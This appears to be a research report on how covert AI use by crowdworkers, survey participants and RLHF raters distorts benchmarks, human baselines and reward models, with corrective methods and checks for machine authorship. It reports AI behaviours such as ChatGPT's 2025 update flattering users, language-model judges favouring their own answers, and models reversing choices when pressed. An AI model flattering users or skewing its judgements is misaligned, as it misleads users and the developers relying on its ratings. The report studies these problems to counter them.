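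Live sessions also take time: ten minutes with each of 200 participants adds up to more than 33 hours for the experimenter. A researcher can save time by supervising a small group, as Zhang, Walatka and colleagues did with their 211 in-person participants, and using it to measure how often the automatic tests wrongly flag honest people. The researcher then at least knows how far to trust a flag on everyone else.

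## What does covert AI use do to human baselines and benchmark labels?

Covert AI use usually makes people and models look more alike than they are. If workers secretly take a benchmark's reference labels from a chatbot, models that resemble that chatbot look more accurate. If participants in a human baseline secretly use one, the baseline moves towards the score people reach with AI help. This often makes a model's lead over people look smaller, but on tasks that people do better than AI, it can make the model's shortfall look smaller instead.

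### How much the numbers move

Suppose a model agrees with real human labels 70% of the time and with AI-made labels 90% of the time. If a share c of the "human" labels secretly come from AI, the measured agreement is

(1 − c) × 70% + c × 90%.

With c = 40%, that is 78%, so the model seems 8 points closer to human judgement than it is.

Contaminated labels can also change a ranking. If a rival model also agrees with people 70% of the time, but with the workers' chatbot only 60% of the time, its measured agreement falls to 66%. It then looks 12 points worse than the first model, even though both agree with people equally often.

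A researcher who knew the contaminated share could correct the error, since (78% − 0.4 × 90%) ÷ 0.6 = 70%. But estimates of covert use vary widely. Assuming a share of 20% would give a corrected figure of 75%, and assuming 50% would give 66%.

Suppose unaided people score 60% on a test and people with AI help score 80%. If 30% of the participants in a human baseline secretly use AI, the measured baseline is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 80% = 66%. A model that scores 75% then seems to lead unaided people by 9 points instead of 15, and one that scores 63% seems worse than them when it is better.

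When AI is bad at a task, covert AI use lowers the human baseline instead of raising it. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) consists of questions that people should find easy, and people working without tools answered 90.8% of them correctly. If 30% of those people had copied their answers from a model that got half the questions right, the baseline would have been about 79%, and the model would have appeared to trail people by 29 points instead of 41.

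### What happens when annotators see a model's answers

Experiments show that AI suggestions can shift labels even more than in the example above. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowdworkers to tag 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York with any of 20 themes. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. GPT-4 tagged the same excerpts.

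GPT-4's answers had an F1 score of 0.47 when compared with labels from people who had worked alone, but the same answers scored 0.79 when compared with labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrongly added labels.

The suggestions changed the findings as well as the score. People applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts when they worked alone and to 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. With the suggestions, a researcher would have concluded that data mattered much more to New Yorkers.

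These workers seem to have kept reading, since they were no faster than the unaided group and failed comprehension checks about as often. They were also more confident in their answers, so asking workers how confident they are wouldn't reveal the problem.

The experiment showed people the suggestions openly, so it measures how strongly AI influences labels but not how often workers use it secretly. Workers who copied a chatbot without reading would presumably agree with it even more. The 0.47 figure is not proof that GPT-4 was bad at the task, since the unaided annotators often disagreed with one another.

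Workers could inflate a model's score even by using a competitor's chatbot. In the same experiment, Meta's Llama model scored 0.44 against unaided people but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels.

AI answers can influence experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to interviews about AI policy in India. They agreed with 44.0% of the topics GPT-4 assigned when they worked alone, and with 71.4% when they could see its answers. They also worked more than twice as fast with its answers. Agreement rose on all four interviews, but the increase ranged from 3 to 53 percentage points, so the sample is too small to show how large the effect usually is.

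### AI-assisted answers are more alike

People who use the same few chatbots tend to give similar answers. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023) reports that crowdworkers' summaries scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity when a detector classified them as AI-written, compared with 27.1% for the others. Part of that gap could come from the detector, which may be more likely to flag generic summaries, whoever wrote them.

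Experiments where the researchers know who wrote each answer avoid that problem. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* compared people's answers to a survey on mental health in the technology industry with answers that a model wrote in the role of particular respondents. People's answers were more alike when the questions were more alike. This relationship was much weaker for the model (a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.55 for people), which gave similar-sounding answers whatever the question.

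The same pattern appears in stories told in software engineering surveys. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) describes suspect answers that set the scene, recounted a specific struggle and ended with an uplifting reflection. This template is obvious only when a researcher reads several answers together.

The damage from lost variety depends on the study. In an opinion survey, it can make the public look more moderate than it is. Suppose half of respondents rate a policy 1 out of 5 and half rate it 5, while a chatbot always answers 3. If 30% of respondents use the chatbot, the average is still 3, but almost a third of the public seems to hold a view that nobody holds. The standard deviation falls from 2 to about 1.7, so the researcher also reports too small a margin of error. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of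 Online Behavioural Research* adds that models over-represent Western norms, so their answers can hide differences between cultures.

Contaminated labels can look better than clean ones when researchers measure how often annotators agree, because high agreement is usually a sign of good data. Suppose two honest workers agree on 70% of items, an honest worker and a chatbot also agree on 70%, and two workers who copy the chatbot always agree. If 40% of workers copy, average agreement rises to about 75%, and the researcher may mistakenly attribute the increase to clearer instructions.

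In writing, AI use reduces the number of unusual ideas. Choi and colleagues also asked their experts to list the topics in a set of interviews. The pair who worked without GPT-4 produced 27 topics, and the pair who saw GPT-4's list produced 12. With two people in each group, individual habits could explain some of the difference, but the pair with GPT-4's list mostly grouped or deleted its topics and added few of their own.

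### Studies that checked their human participants

Some recent studies have checked their human baselines for AI use. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel models' outputs are, recruited its human baseline on Prolific. It excluded two responses because they contained odd subheadings and markdown, the formatting code that chatbots often use. This check catches only people who pasted an answer without tidying it. Any AI-written answers left in the baseline would make people look less original, and models more original by comparison.

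*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people and language models reason alike on everyday problems. A study would also find this if some of the people were using language models. To check for this, the researchers measured how closely each participant's answers matched those of two models. A large group of bots should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was only one. This is good evidence against a large group of bots, but a single cluster could still include a few bots, or many people who asked a chatbot about some of the questions.

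*Just Be Human* (2026) tests a way of telling models from people. The study removed 86 of its 1,000 Prolific participants, half of them for taking more than 15 minutes, but acknowledges that some of the remaining 914 might still have used AI. It argues that this would make the method look worse than it is, because any AI answer the method caught would be counted as a human wrongly labeled as AI.

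Running the analysis both with and without suspected AI users, as Velutharambath and colleagues recommend, is more informative. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) studied how well chatbots persuade people, and an AI-text detector flagged 92 of its 1,500 participants. For 79 of them, the flagged text included their messages to the chatbot, so the chatbot may have been trying to persuade another chatbot. The study repeated every planned test without the flagged participants, and its main conclusions held, though they could still depend on AI users the detector missed.

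Other researchers leave AI answers in their data. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had found such answers. Of these, 25 excluded them, 12 kept them with a label and six kept them with no special treatment. Anyone who later reuses those six datasets may assume that humans wrote all the answers.

Baselines from public competitions have the same problem. *CodeElo* (2025) rates models on the scale that Codeforces, a programming contest website, uses for its human members. In November 2024, a rating of 1,603 was enough to reach the 90th percentile. Pan, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *FAIR* that AI-assisted cheating in online contests is rising, although most platforms ban it. Cheats who climb the rankings push honest contestants down, so a model ranked against all of them would look weaker relative to unaided people than it is. At in-person contests such as the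 International Olympiad in Informatics, organizers search contestants and cut off internet access. The results are a cleaner baseline, but only for a small elite.

### How to run a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 reporting standard, asks developers to report how long participants had, what tools they could use, how they were motivated and whether any seemed to ignore the instructions. In its sample report, biology experts work remotely with internet access but no AI, for $200 an hour plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score. Without an incentive, participants may not try, which would make the baseline too low. But a bonus also rewards anyone who breaks the AI ban while working unsupervised.

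Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared beginners who had AI with beginners who had only the internet. They designed the study to remove the temptation to use AI covertly. Most people on the written tasks were staff who worked in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for right answers. The no-AI group had to use Google's "Web" tab to avoid its AI summaries, and the study's platform logged every request to a model.

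Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The researchers couldn't rule out that some of the no-AI group had used a chatbot elsewhere, which would make the real difference larger. If one in ten of that group's answers had secretly come from a chatbot and been as accurate as the AI group's, the true ratio would be about 6.4. Covert AI use in a study of dangerous knowledge therefore makes AI look safer than it is.

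Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system, and using a sample that represents adults with at least a secondary education. This is a sensible standard, but such a sample is much easier to recruit online than to supervise.

Strict rules are practical for short questions. *Humanity's First Exam* allowed only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and banned AI, web searches, calculators and copying and pasting. Four people answered each question, typically in a minute or two. Its 90.8% baseline has a different weakness, because the researchers dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people got right. People scored 80.3% on the full set.

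Long tasks need more compromise, since few experts will spend days writing code by hand. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested skill at designing AI experiments. It banned its 24 experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, but gave experts and models the same AI programmer to run the experiments. The programmer wasn't told whether it was working for a person or a model.

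Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable results with 2.3 times the efficiency of the expert baseline. That baseline was the best human attempt at each task, so one expert who secretly consulted a strong model could have set it. If that happened, Opus 5.5's lead over unaided experts is probably larger than measured.

Supervision seems to limit covert AI use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared students' answers to maths word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, and to problems based on graphs. After ChatGPT came out, students in unsupervised tests gradually became 11.6% faster at the word problems relative to the graph problems. In supervised tests the gap didn't change. Researchers can use the same comparison to estimate cheating in a group without accusing anyone.

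But a ban that everyone obeys can still distort a baseline. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, paid software developers to do some of their tasks with AI and some without. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Other developers declined to take part. The study therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks the study underestimated how much AI speeds up developers.

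Some human baselines openly allow AI use. The 420 people in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) could use AI tools to look things up, as long as they didn't rely on them entirely. This reasonably reflects how people now work, but the results aren't comparable with an unaided baseline, even if both are labeled "human".

### Could AI-assisted labels be better?

The strongest argument for tolerating AI use is that it often improves the work. In the summary study, summaries classified as AI-written kept 40.1% of the essential keywords, while those classified as human kept 31.2%. Directly asking people not to use AI also led to fewer keywords being kept, even in summaries that the detector judged human. Keywords are a reasonable measure of quality because an earlier study found that they closely matched people's ratings.

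But the task came from research on how information gets lost when people summarise a text. Better summaries from a chatbot would have ruined that research, because its subject was the mistakes people make.

Even when the goal is a correct answer, better labels don't always make a better benchmark. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) distinguishes a model's agreement with the truth from its agreement with human labels, which contain mistakes. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, human labels are right 80% of the time, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the labels' mistakes. The model and the labels agree when both are right (72%) or both are wrong (2%), so the model scores 74%.

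If the workers had secretly used a different AI that was right 95% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, the model would score 86%, which is closer to the truth. If they had used the tested model itself, it would score 100%. Different models often make the same mistakes, so the real score would usually fall between 86% and 100%. AI labels improve a benchmark only if their errors are independent of the tested model's, and researchers can't check this if they don't know the workers used AI.

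| What the researcher wants to know | Does covert AI use spoil the answer? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a statement is true or a calculation correct | Yes, if the AI shares the tested model's mistakes | The answers themselves |
| What people believe, prefer or find offensive | Yes, even if the AI's answer is sensible | That a person answered unaided |
| How well people do a task alone | Yes | Supervision |
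| How well people do a task with their usual tools | Yes, if nobody records the tools | Which tools each person used |

### Combining AI labels with a small human sample

Researchers who can't afford thousands of supervised answers can label everything with AI openly and use a small human sample to correct the result. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a simple version:

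corrected average = AI average on all items − average AI error on the human-checked sample.

Suppose a model labels 10,000 comments and marks 46% of them as offensive. People then label 500 of the comments, chosen at random. The model marked 70 comments as offensive that people didn't, and missed 20 that people did. Its rate is therefore (70 − 20) ÷ 500 = 10 percentage points too high, so the corrected figure is 36%.

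This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the researcher repeated the whole process many times. It is unbiased however bad the model is, but a bad model saves little work. In the example, the 95% margin of error is about 3.7 points, compared with 4.2 for the 500 human labels alone. If the model had wrongly flagged only 15 of the 500 comments and missed five, the margin would be about 2 points, about the same as with 2,200 human labels alone.

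Replacing the AI's label with the human one wherever both exist doesn't work. In the example, 500 human labels and 9,500 AI labels would give an average of 45.5%, almost as wrong as before. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares this shortcut with proper corrections, and notes that one of them requires each item to have a known, nonzero chance of being labeled by a person. A researcher who checks only the comments that look interesting can't tell how well the model's errors on those comments represent its errors on the rest.

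Newer versions use the human labels more efficiently. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes an adjustable weight on the AI's labels, which a researcher can set so that the result is at least as precise as one from the human sample alone. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) sends people more of the items where the model's confidence suggests it may be wrong, then adjusts for the uneven sampling. For subjective questions, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) collects more human answers from the demographic groups whose views the model predicts worst and estimates each group's average separately, which preserves some of the disagreement that a single AI label would erase.

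These methods correct averages but don't correct individual labels. The researcher in the example knows that about 36% of the comments are offensive, but still doesn't know which unchecked comments the model got wrong, so the AI's labels remain a poor answer key.

The correction also fails if workers secretly use AI to label the human sample. If they took 200 of the 500 labels from the same model, its measured error would fall from 10 points to 6, and the corrected figure would be 40% instead of 36%. The sample is small enough to supervise, though. Unaided workers in the New York experiment by Schroeder and colleagues averaged 54 seconds per label, and at that rate 500 labels would take seven and a half hours.

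## What happens to human feedback when raters use AI?

When raters secretly ask a chatbot which answer is better, the developer unknowingly trains its model on the chatbot's judgement instead of people's. In one large experiment, a reward model trained on AI ratings predicted people's choices less well than one trained on human ratings. The developer also loses an independent check on faults that chatbots share, such as flattery.

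### From a rating to a trained model

A new language model only predicts text, so developers have to teach it to give good answers. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI describes first training the model on a broad set of ideal responses, including some that people wrote. If a contractor gets one of these responses from a chatbot instead of writing it, the new model learns to imitate that chatbot.

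People then judge the model's own answers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how hundreds of contractors do this for OpenAI. They read a real ChatGPT user's message, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several replies. A contractor could hand any of these steps to a chatbot.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the remaining steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If several people rated the same answer, the developer combines their ratings, for example by majority vote. The developer then trains a reward model to predict the ratings and uses its scores to train the language model. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the ratings, but any AI-made ratings still affect the trained model.

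Majority voting works badly when raters copy the same chatbot. Suppose three people each pick the better answer 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If two of them copy a chatbot that is also right 70% of the time, they always outvote the third, and the majority is right only 70% of the time.

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula:

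probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Suppose people choose a frank answer over a flattering one 60% of the time, while a chatbot chooses the flattering one 90% of the time. If 30% of raters copy the chatbot's choices, the flattering answer wins 55% of the comparisons (0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 90%). Two answers get equal scores when each wins half the comparisons, so the flattering answer's score goes from 0.4 below the frank one's to 0.2 above it.

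Training then exaggerates that small lead. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised version of training that in effect multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(strength × score). If a model at first gives the frank and the flattering answer equally often, training on honest ratings with a strength of 10, which I chose for illustration, would leave it flattering about 2% of the time. Training on the contaminated ratings instead would leave it flattering 88% of the time. In this example, training switches from favouring the frank answer to favouring the flattering one once more than 20% of raters copy the chatbot.

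### Contractors dismissed for using AI

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). The article was based on internal documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors. According to one document, the projects can involve more than 10,000 people.

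Some contractors review the work of others, partly to catch AI use. The reviewers may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation software, or detectors such as GPTZero, which their instructions call unreliable. They must "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue", looking for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and suspiciously fast work. They mustn't tell contractors why they suspect them, because that would help people hide their AI use. The caution about detectors is sensible, but contractors can't easily answer an accusation without knowing the grounds for it.

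Two of the three contractors said people had been dismissed for using AI. One contractor admitted using it ("I just needed a little boost") and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects" and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. The company and the contractors agree that the problem exists, but neither gave a rate. One contractor said that colleagues often post examples on Slack and ask "Is this AI?", and that the answer is usually yes. These examples are weak evidence of the overall rate, since people post only work that already looks suspicious.

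A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told 404 Media that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst ones. They doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters, which is reasonable if few others do the same. Sabotage is worse than guessing because a reversed rating cancels out an honest one, while a guess is right about half the time. A ban on AI doesn't prevent either practice, and most of the signs that reviewers look for wouldn't reveal it.

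### Earlier problems at Scale AI

Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, had similar trouble on Bulba Experts, a project for Google that was supposed to employ specialists. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises a report by Inc. magazine based on Scale's internal documents. Between March 2023 and April 2024, the project attracted large amounts of what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, an AI-text detector.

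A former manager told Inc. there weren't enough staff to track down the spammers, and some of those caught came back by disguising their location. A Scale spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. The documents are good evidence that workers sent AI text to Scale, but they don't show how much of it reached Google or affected its models.

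Scale also punished some people by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible spreadsheets that labelled some contractors as "cheating", and documents naming people the company had "mistakenly banned". The "cheating" label could cover many kinds of misconduct, so the spreadsheets can't be used to count AI users.

### Would a chatbot choose the same answer as a person?

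*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) used 155,577 votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged the same pairs and agreed with the human voter 68% of the time. With ties removed, random guessing would have agreed 50% of the time.

People often disagree with one another too. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people on Prolific compared answers from a widely used feedback dataset and agreed with its existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The two percentages come from different questions, so they don't show that Gemini is better than a person at predicting people's choices. But they suggest a developer would struggle to spot a chatbot's ratings by looking for odd choices. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) makes the related point that annotators legitimately differ, so individual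 ratings have no correct answer to check against.

Human ratings can be shallow. After Wu's participants chose between two answers, the next page sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had preferred it. They didn't notice the switch in 91% of 200 such trials. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many ratings express no real preference. Even if a developer eliminated covert AI use, the ratings would still contain noise from the human raters.

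A chatbot may also favor its own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge their own and each other's answers. For programming problems, the researchers ran tests to check whether each answer worked. They then compared how often a judge passed its own failed answers with how often it passed failed answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no bias.

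| Judge | Ratio on programming problems | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 97% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 6.0 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 77% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | 65% |

GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so its ratio, though alarming, compares rare mistakes. On medical conversations, where quality is more subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Some judges there, including Llama 4 Maverick, were less lenient towards their own answers than towards other models'. *UDA* (2025) also found that self-preference varied widely between models, from −38% to +90% on one dataset.

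A model could rate its own answers highly because they are good, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores with separate judgements of quality. Familiar wording seems to explain only part of a model's preference for its own answers. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges were only slightly more likely to choose the text they found more predictable, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a text's surprisingness and the judge's preference.

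Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was strongest when judges compared two answers side by side, a common format for human feedback. Its effect on training depends on which models wrote the answers. If a contractor asks ChatGPT to choose between two replies from the same version of ChatGPT, self-preference should have little effect on the choice. If one reply comes from a competitor's model, the bias could affect which model appears better.

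### What bad ratings do to a reward model

Researchers have mostly tested reward models with random errors, and these tests may understate the harm from AI-made ratings. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some or all of the ratings in a training set with random ones. The reward model's average score on a standard test was 0.843 with the original ratings, 0.804 when a quarter were random, 0.757 when half were random, and 0.532, close to guessing, when all were random.

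Wu reversed some of the ratings instead and found that a reward model can get worse while its accuracy barely changes. Reversing 10% of the ratings lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most developers to investigate. Accuracy measures only how often the model gives the preferred answer the higher score, not how much higher. The gap between the scores shrank steadily as more ratings were reversed. It halved when 16% were reversed in the smaller of the two models Wu tested, and when 33% were reversed in the larger one.

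Wu then had each faulty reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to a question, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original ratings. As the number of answers grew, every faulty model gave its picks higher scores, but the model trained with half its ratings reversed did no better than picking at random. A developer who watched only the faulty model's scores would have thought training was going well.

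Which ratings are wrong matters too. When Wu reversed the 30% of ratings with the clearest winners, the reward model's preference changed on 23% of pairs. When Wu reversed the 30% that were hardest to call, it changed on 40%. Raters probably use chatbots more on hard comparisons, where they most want help. But a chatbot doesn't reverse every rating, so Wu's figures are a guide to the worst case.

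To test AI-made ratings directly, Driss and colleagues trained small reward models on 45,000 human ratings, on 110,000 ratings from Gemini, and on both together, then measured how well each predicted human choices on expert-level questions. Models trained on human ratings alone predicted best, and those trained on Gemini ratings alone predicted poorly. Adding Gemini's ratings to the human ones did not improve the predictions, even though it more than tripled the training data.

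A dataset secretly contaminated with AI ratings might look much like the combined one, except that the developer would think it had 155,000 human ratings. The experiment doesn't show exactly how much harm that mistake would do, since it tested one AI judge and scored reward models by how well they predicted human votes, which favours human training data. Driss and colleagues also mixed in 10,000 ratings that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. These made the reward model worse, particularly when there were few genuine ratings to outweigh them.

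### Losing the check on flattery

Human feedback can teach a model to flatter. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

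Those clicks came from real users. But people also gave the clearest warning before the release, when some testers told OpenAI the model seemed slightly "off". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI released it anyway because users in trials liked it.

Most feedback is less one-sided than the clicks were. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human preferences and found that people chose the more validating answer only slightly more often. The largest differences often came when the user was right and agreeing was appropriate.

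OpenAI now uses contractors to look for excessive flattery, among other faults. If they pass the question to a chatbot, the check depends on a model that may have the same fault. Wu tested 15 language models by having each one compare two answers and explain its choice, then explicitly pressing it to choose the other answer. Among the 13 models that Wu could test cleanly, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. A rater who tells a chatbot "I think the second answer is better" may get that opinion back with a convincing explanation.

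Written instructions don't always remove an AI rater's biases. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had Google's Gemma model choose between answers according to Claude's published constitution, which explicitly discourages flattery. A reward model trained on Gemma's choices still rewarded flattery. This bias was visible because the reward model gave each kind of behaviour a separate weight, and a second version prevented undesirable behaviours from getting a positive weight. A contractor secretly using a chatbot is unlikely to give it such careful instructions, and the developer won't know there is a bias to correct.

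### Does AI feedback cause model collapse?

Model collapse is the deterioration of AI models trained on the output of earlier models. 404 Media presented the dismissed contractors as a possible contributor to it. Whether that worry is justified depends partly on the definition of collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight in a review of 28 papers, ranging from any loss of accuracy to the disappearance of rare kinds of data.

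The main dispute is whether AI text replaces human text or is added to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) analysed a series of simple statistical models, each trained on data from the one before. The error grew steadily with each generation when new data replaced the old, but stayed below a fairly small limit when new data accumulated alongside the original human data. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that developers usually accumulate data, so predictions of disaster assume unrealistic conditions. They still take seriously the risk of losing rare kinds of text.

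Two other results seem contradictory but can both be true, because they address different questions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) concerns models that get worse without limit over many generations. It proves that this collapse is unavoidable when AI-made data completely replaces real data, but argues that keeping even 1% real data makes a fundamental difference. *Context Collapse* (2026) concerns whether adding more data still helps, and describes a proof that as little as 0.1% AI-made data can stop a model from improving.

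These studies are mostly about pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of text. They apply fairly well to contractors' written answers, which are also text, but less directly to ratings, where it matters more who does the choosing. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites research showing that when people select which AI outputs to keep for training, repeated rounds can bring a model closer to what they want, while hostile selection disrupts this. If raters ask the current model to choose, nobody outside the training loop is guiding the model.

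Covert AI use could also lead a developer to replace human feedback with AI output, rather than add to it, without noticing. Suppose a company collects new feedback for each model and discards the old batch. If a growing share of raters consult the latest chatbot, each model learns more from its predecessor's judgement, while the company still records every batch as human ratings.

Even honest raters may not be fully independent of the systems they rate. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a loop in which a system's outputs gradually change what people like, and those new preferences then guide its training. Someone who reads chatbot answers all day may come to think good writing resembles those answers.

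### When developers choose AI feedback

Many developers openly use AI feedback, in which a model rates answers using a set of principles or a marking guide. This is far cheaper than paying people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) names more than a dozen models used to label preferences and explains that they received largely the same guidelines as the human annotators. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* presents its findings as support for feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight, because this avoids human raters' biases. That is a fair argument if the AI judge doesn't have the same biases, but the Gemma experiment suggests that it may.

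The AI's judgement can be equally poor in both cases. What the developer can do about it is very different:

| Problem | Declared AI feedback | Covert AI use by raters |
|---|---|---|
| The AI judge favours flattery or its own style | The developer can compare it with human ratings and correct it | The bias passes for human opinion |
| Several ratings come from one model | The developer counts them as one judge | The developer counts them as several people |
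| The judge's instructions were poor | The developer can rewrite them and run the ratings again | Nobody has a record of the instructions |
| Conversations contain personal information | The developer decides which systems receive them | A rater may paste them into another company's chatbot |

The last row describes a possibility that Cox does not report. But the ChatGPT messages that contractors read can include sensitive details that OpenAI's filter missed, so a contractor who carelessly pastes a message elsewhere could expose a user who never agreed to share those details.

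The developer also pays for human work but gets feedback it could have generated itself for much less. If it uses AI feedback openly, it makes the best use of its money by spending the savings on careful human ratings.

Driss and colleagues use a small set of trusted ratings to decide how much weight to give each training example. Their method checks how changing the weights affects predictions on the trusted set, then adjusts them to improve those predictions. With 3,000 trusted expert comparisons, training on human and Gemini ratings together worked better than training on the human ratings alone. The method also learned to give the bot ratings less weight without using Arena's flags.

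In principle, a developer could use this method to limit the harm from covert AI use without identifying the raters responsible. The developer would have to supervise the people who supply the trusted set, as with the small human samples that correct AI labels. At five minutes a comparison, the trusted set would take 250 hours of work.

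## How can an evaluator check that a machine produced a result?

The easiest way to rule out people secretly doing the work is to ask for more than they could do in the time allowed. A stronger check is to run the system on machines the evaluator controls, with no outside connection. If the vendor won't hand over its system, the evaluator has to rely on technical evidence, such as statistical tests, statements signed by a chip, or mathematical proofs that a particular model did the computation. Since 2026, these proofs have taken much less computation to produce, but they don't rule out a person writing the model's input or choosing among its outputs.

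### Asking for more work than people could do

Suppose a company says its software reads invoices, and a person would need two minutes to type in the details of each one. An evaluator uploads 1,200 invoices at three in the morning, without warning, and gets all the details back within five minutes. Typing them by hand would take 2,400 minutes, so the company would have needed 480 people typing at once.

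This test doesn't rule out a little human help. If staff handled only the 60 least legible invoices, at two minutes each, 24 people could finish them in five minutes. The evaluator should record when each result comes back, because one person can't have spent two minutes on an invoice that came back in ten seconds. A company could beat that check by splitting each invoice among several workers, but it would then need more workers on duty at once.

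If the illegible invoices take minutes longer than the others, the evaluator has a reason to ask whether staff are processing them. The delay doesn't prove it, since software can be slow too.

Small tests run at night, on weekends and on public holidays can reveal a workforce that keeps office hours. If accuracy drops on a holiday in the country where the vendor's contractors live, people are probably doing some of the work. Steady accuracy is weaker evidence of automation, because a company can pay for night shifts, as Facebook did for its assistant M.

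These checks fail if the vendor recognises the tester, as Nate allegedly did using a list of investors' email addresses. The evaluator needs accounts with ordinary names, payment cards and internet connections, and requests like those that real customers send. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) sets the same condition for tests of language models, because a provider that spots a suspicious request can send it to a better model.

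An evaluator can test a robot by switching off its network connection. If the robot keeps folding shirts, nobody is operating it remotely. If it stops, the test is inconclusive, because the robot's software may run on a distant server.

Any customer or investor can run these checks, but a pass shows only that some machine did most of the work. Staff who paste invoices into a chatbot might be fast enough to pass, and the vendor could be reselling a competitor's model.

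### Tests that admit agents and exclude people

Some websites use the same difference in speed to screen visitors. Their reverse CAPTCHAs are meant to let AI agents in and keep people out, whereas an ordinary CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Humanproof's *Reverse CAPTCHA API*, for example, gives the visitor three seconds to solve a computational problem.

Browser Use, a company that makes tools for AI agents, tried a sign-up test to check that the user was a machine. In *Prove You Are a Robot*, Secilmis describes a maths problem with random capitals, stray symbols and numbers spelled out in a randomly chosen language. In one version, written partly in the invented language Toki Pona, the problem was to find how far a bird flies between two approaching trains. Browser Use retired the test in August 2026 and now tells most users to create an access key and give it to their agent.

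Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *aCAPTCHA*, point out that a script of about ten lines can pass most of the earlier tests, so passing shows that the visitor is automated but not that it is an AI agent. Their own test gives the visitor a limited time to get through a series of web pages, where each step depends on understanding and remembering the earlier ones. They tried it on real agents but simulated human thinking speed instead of using human participants.

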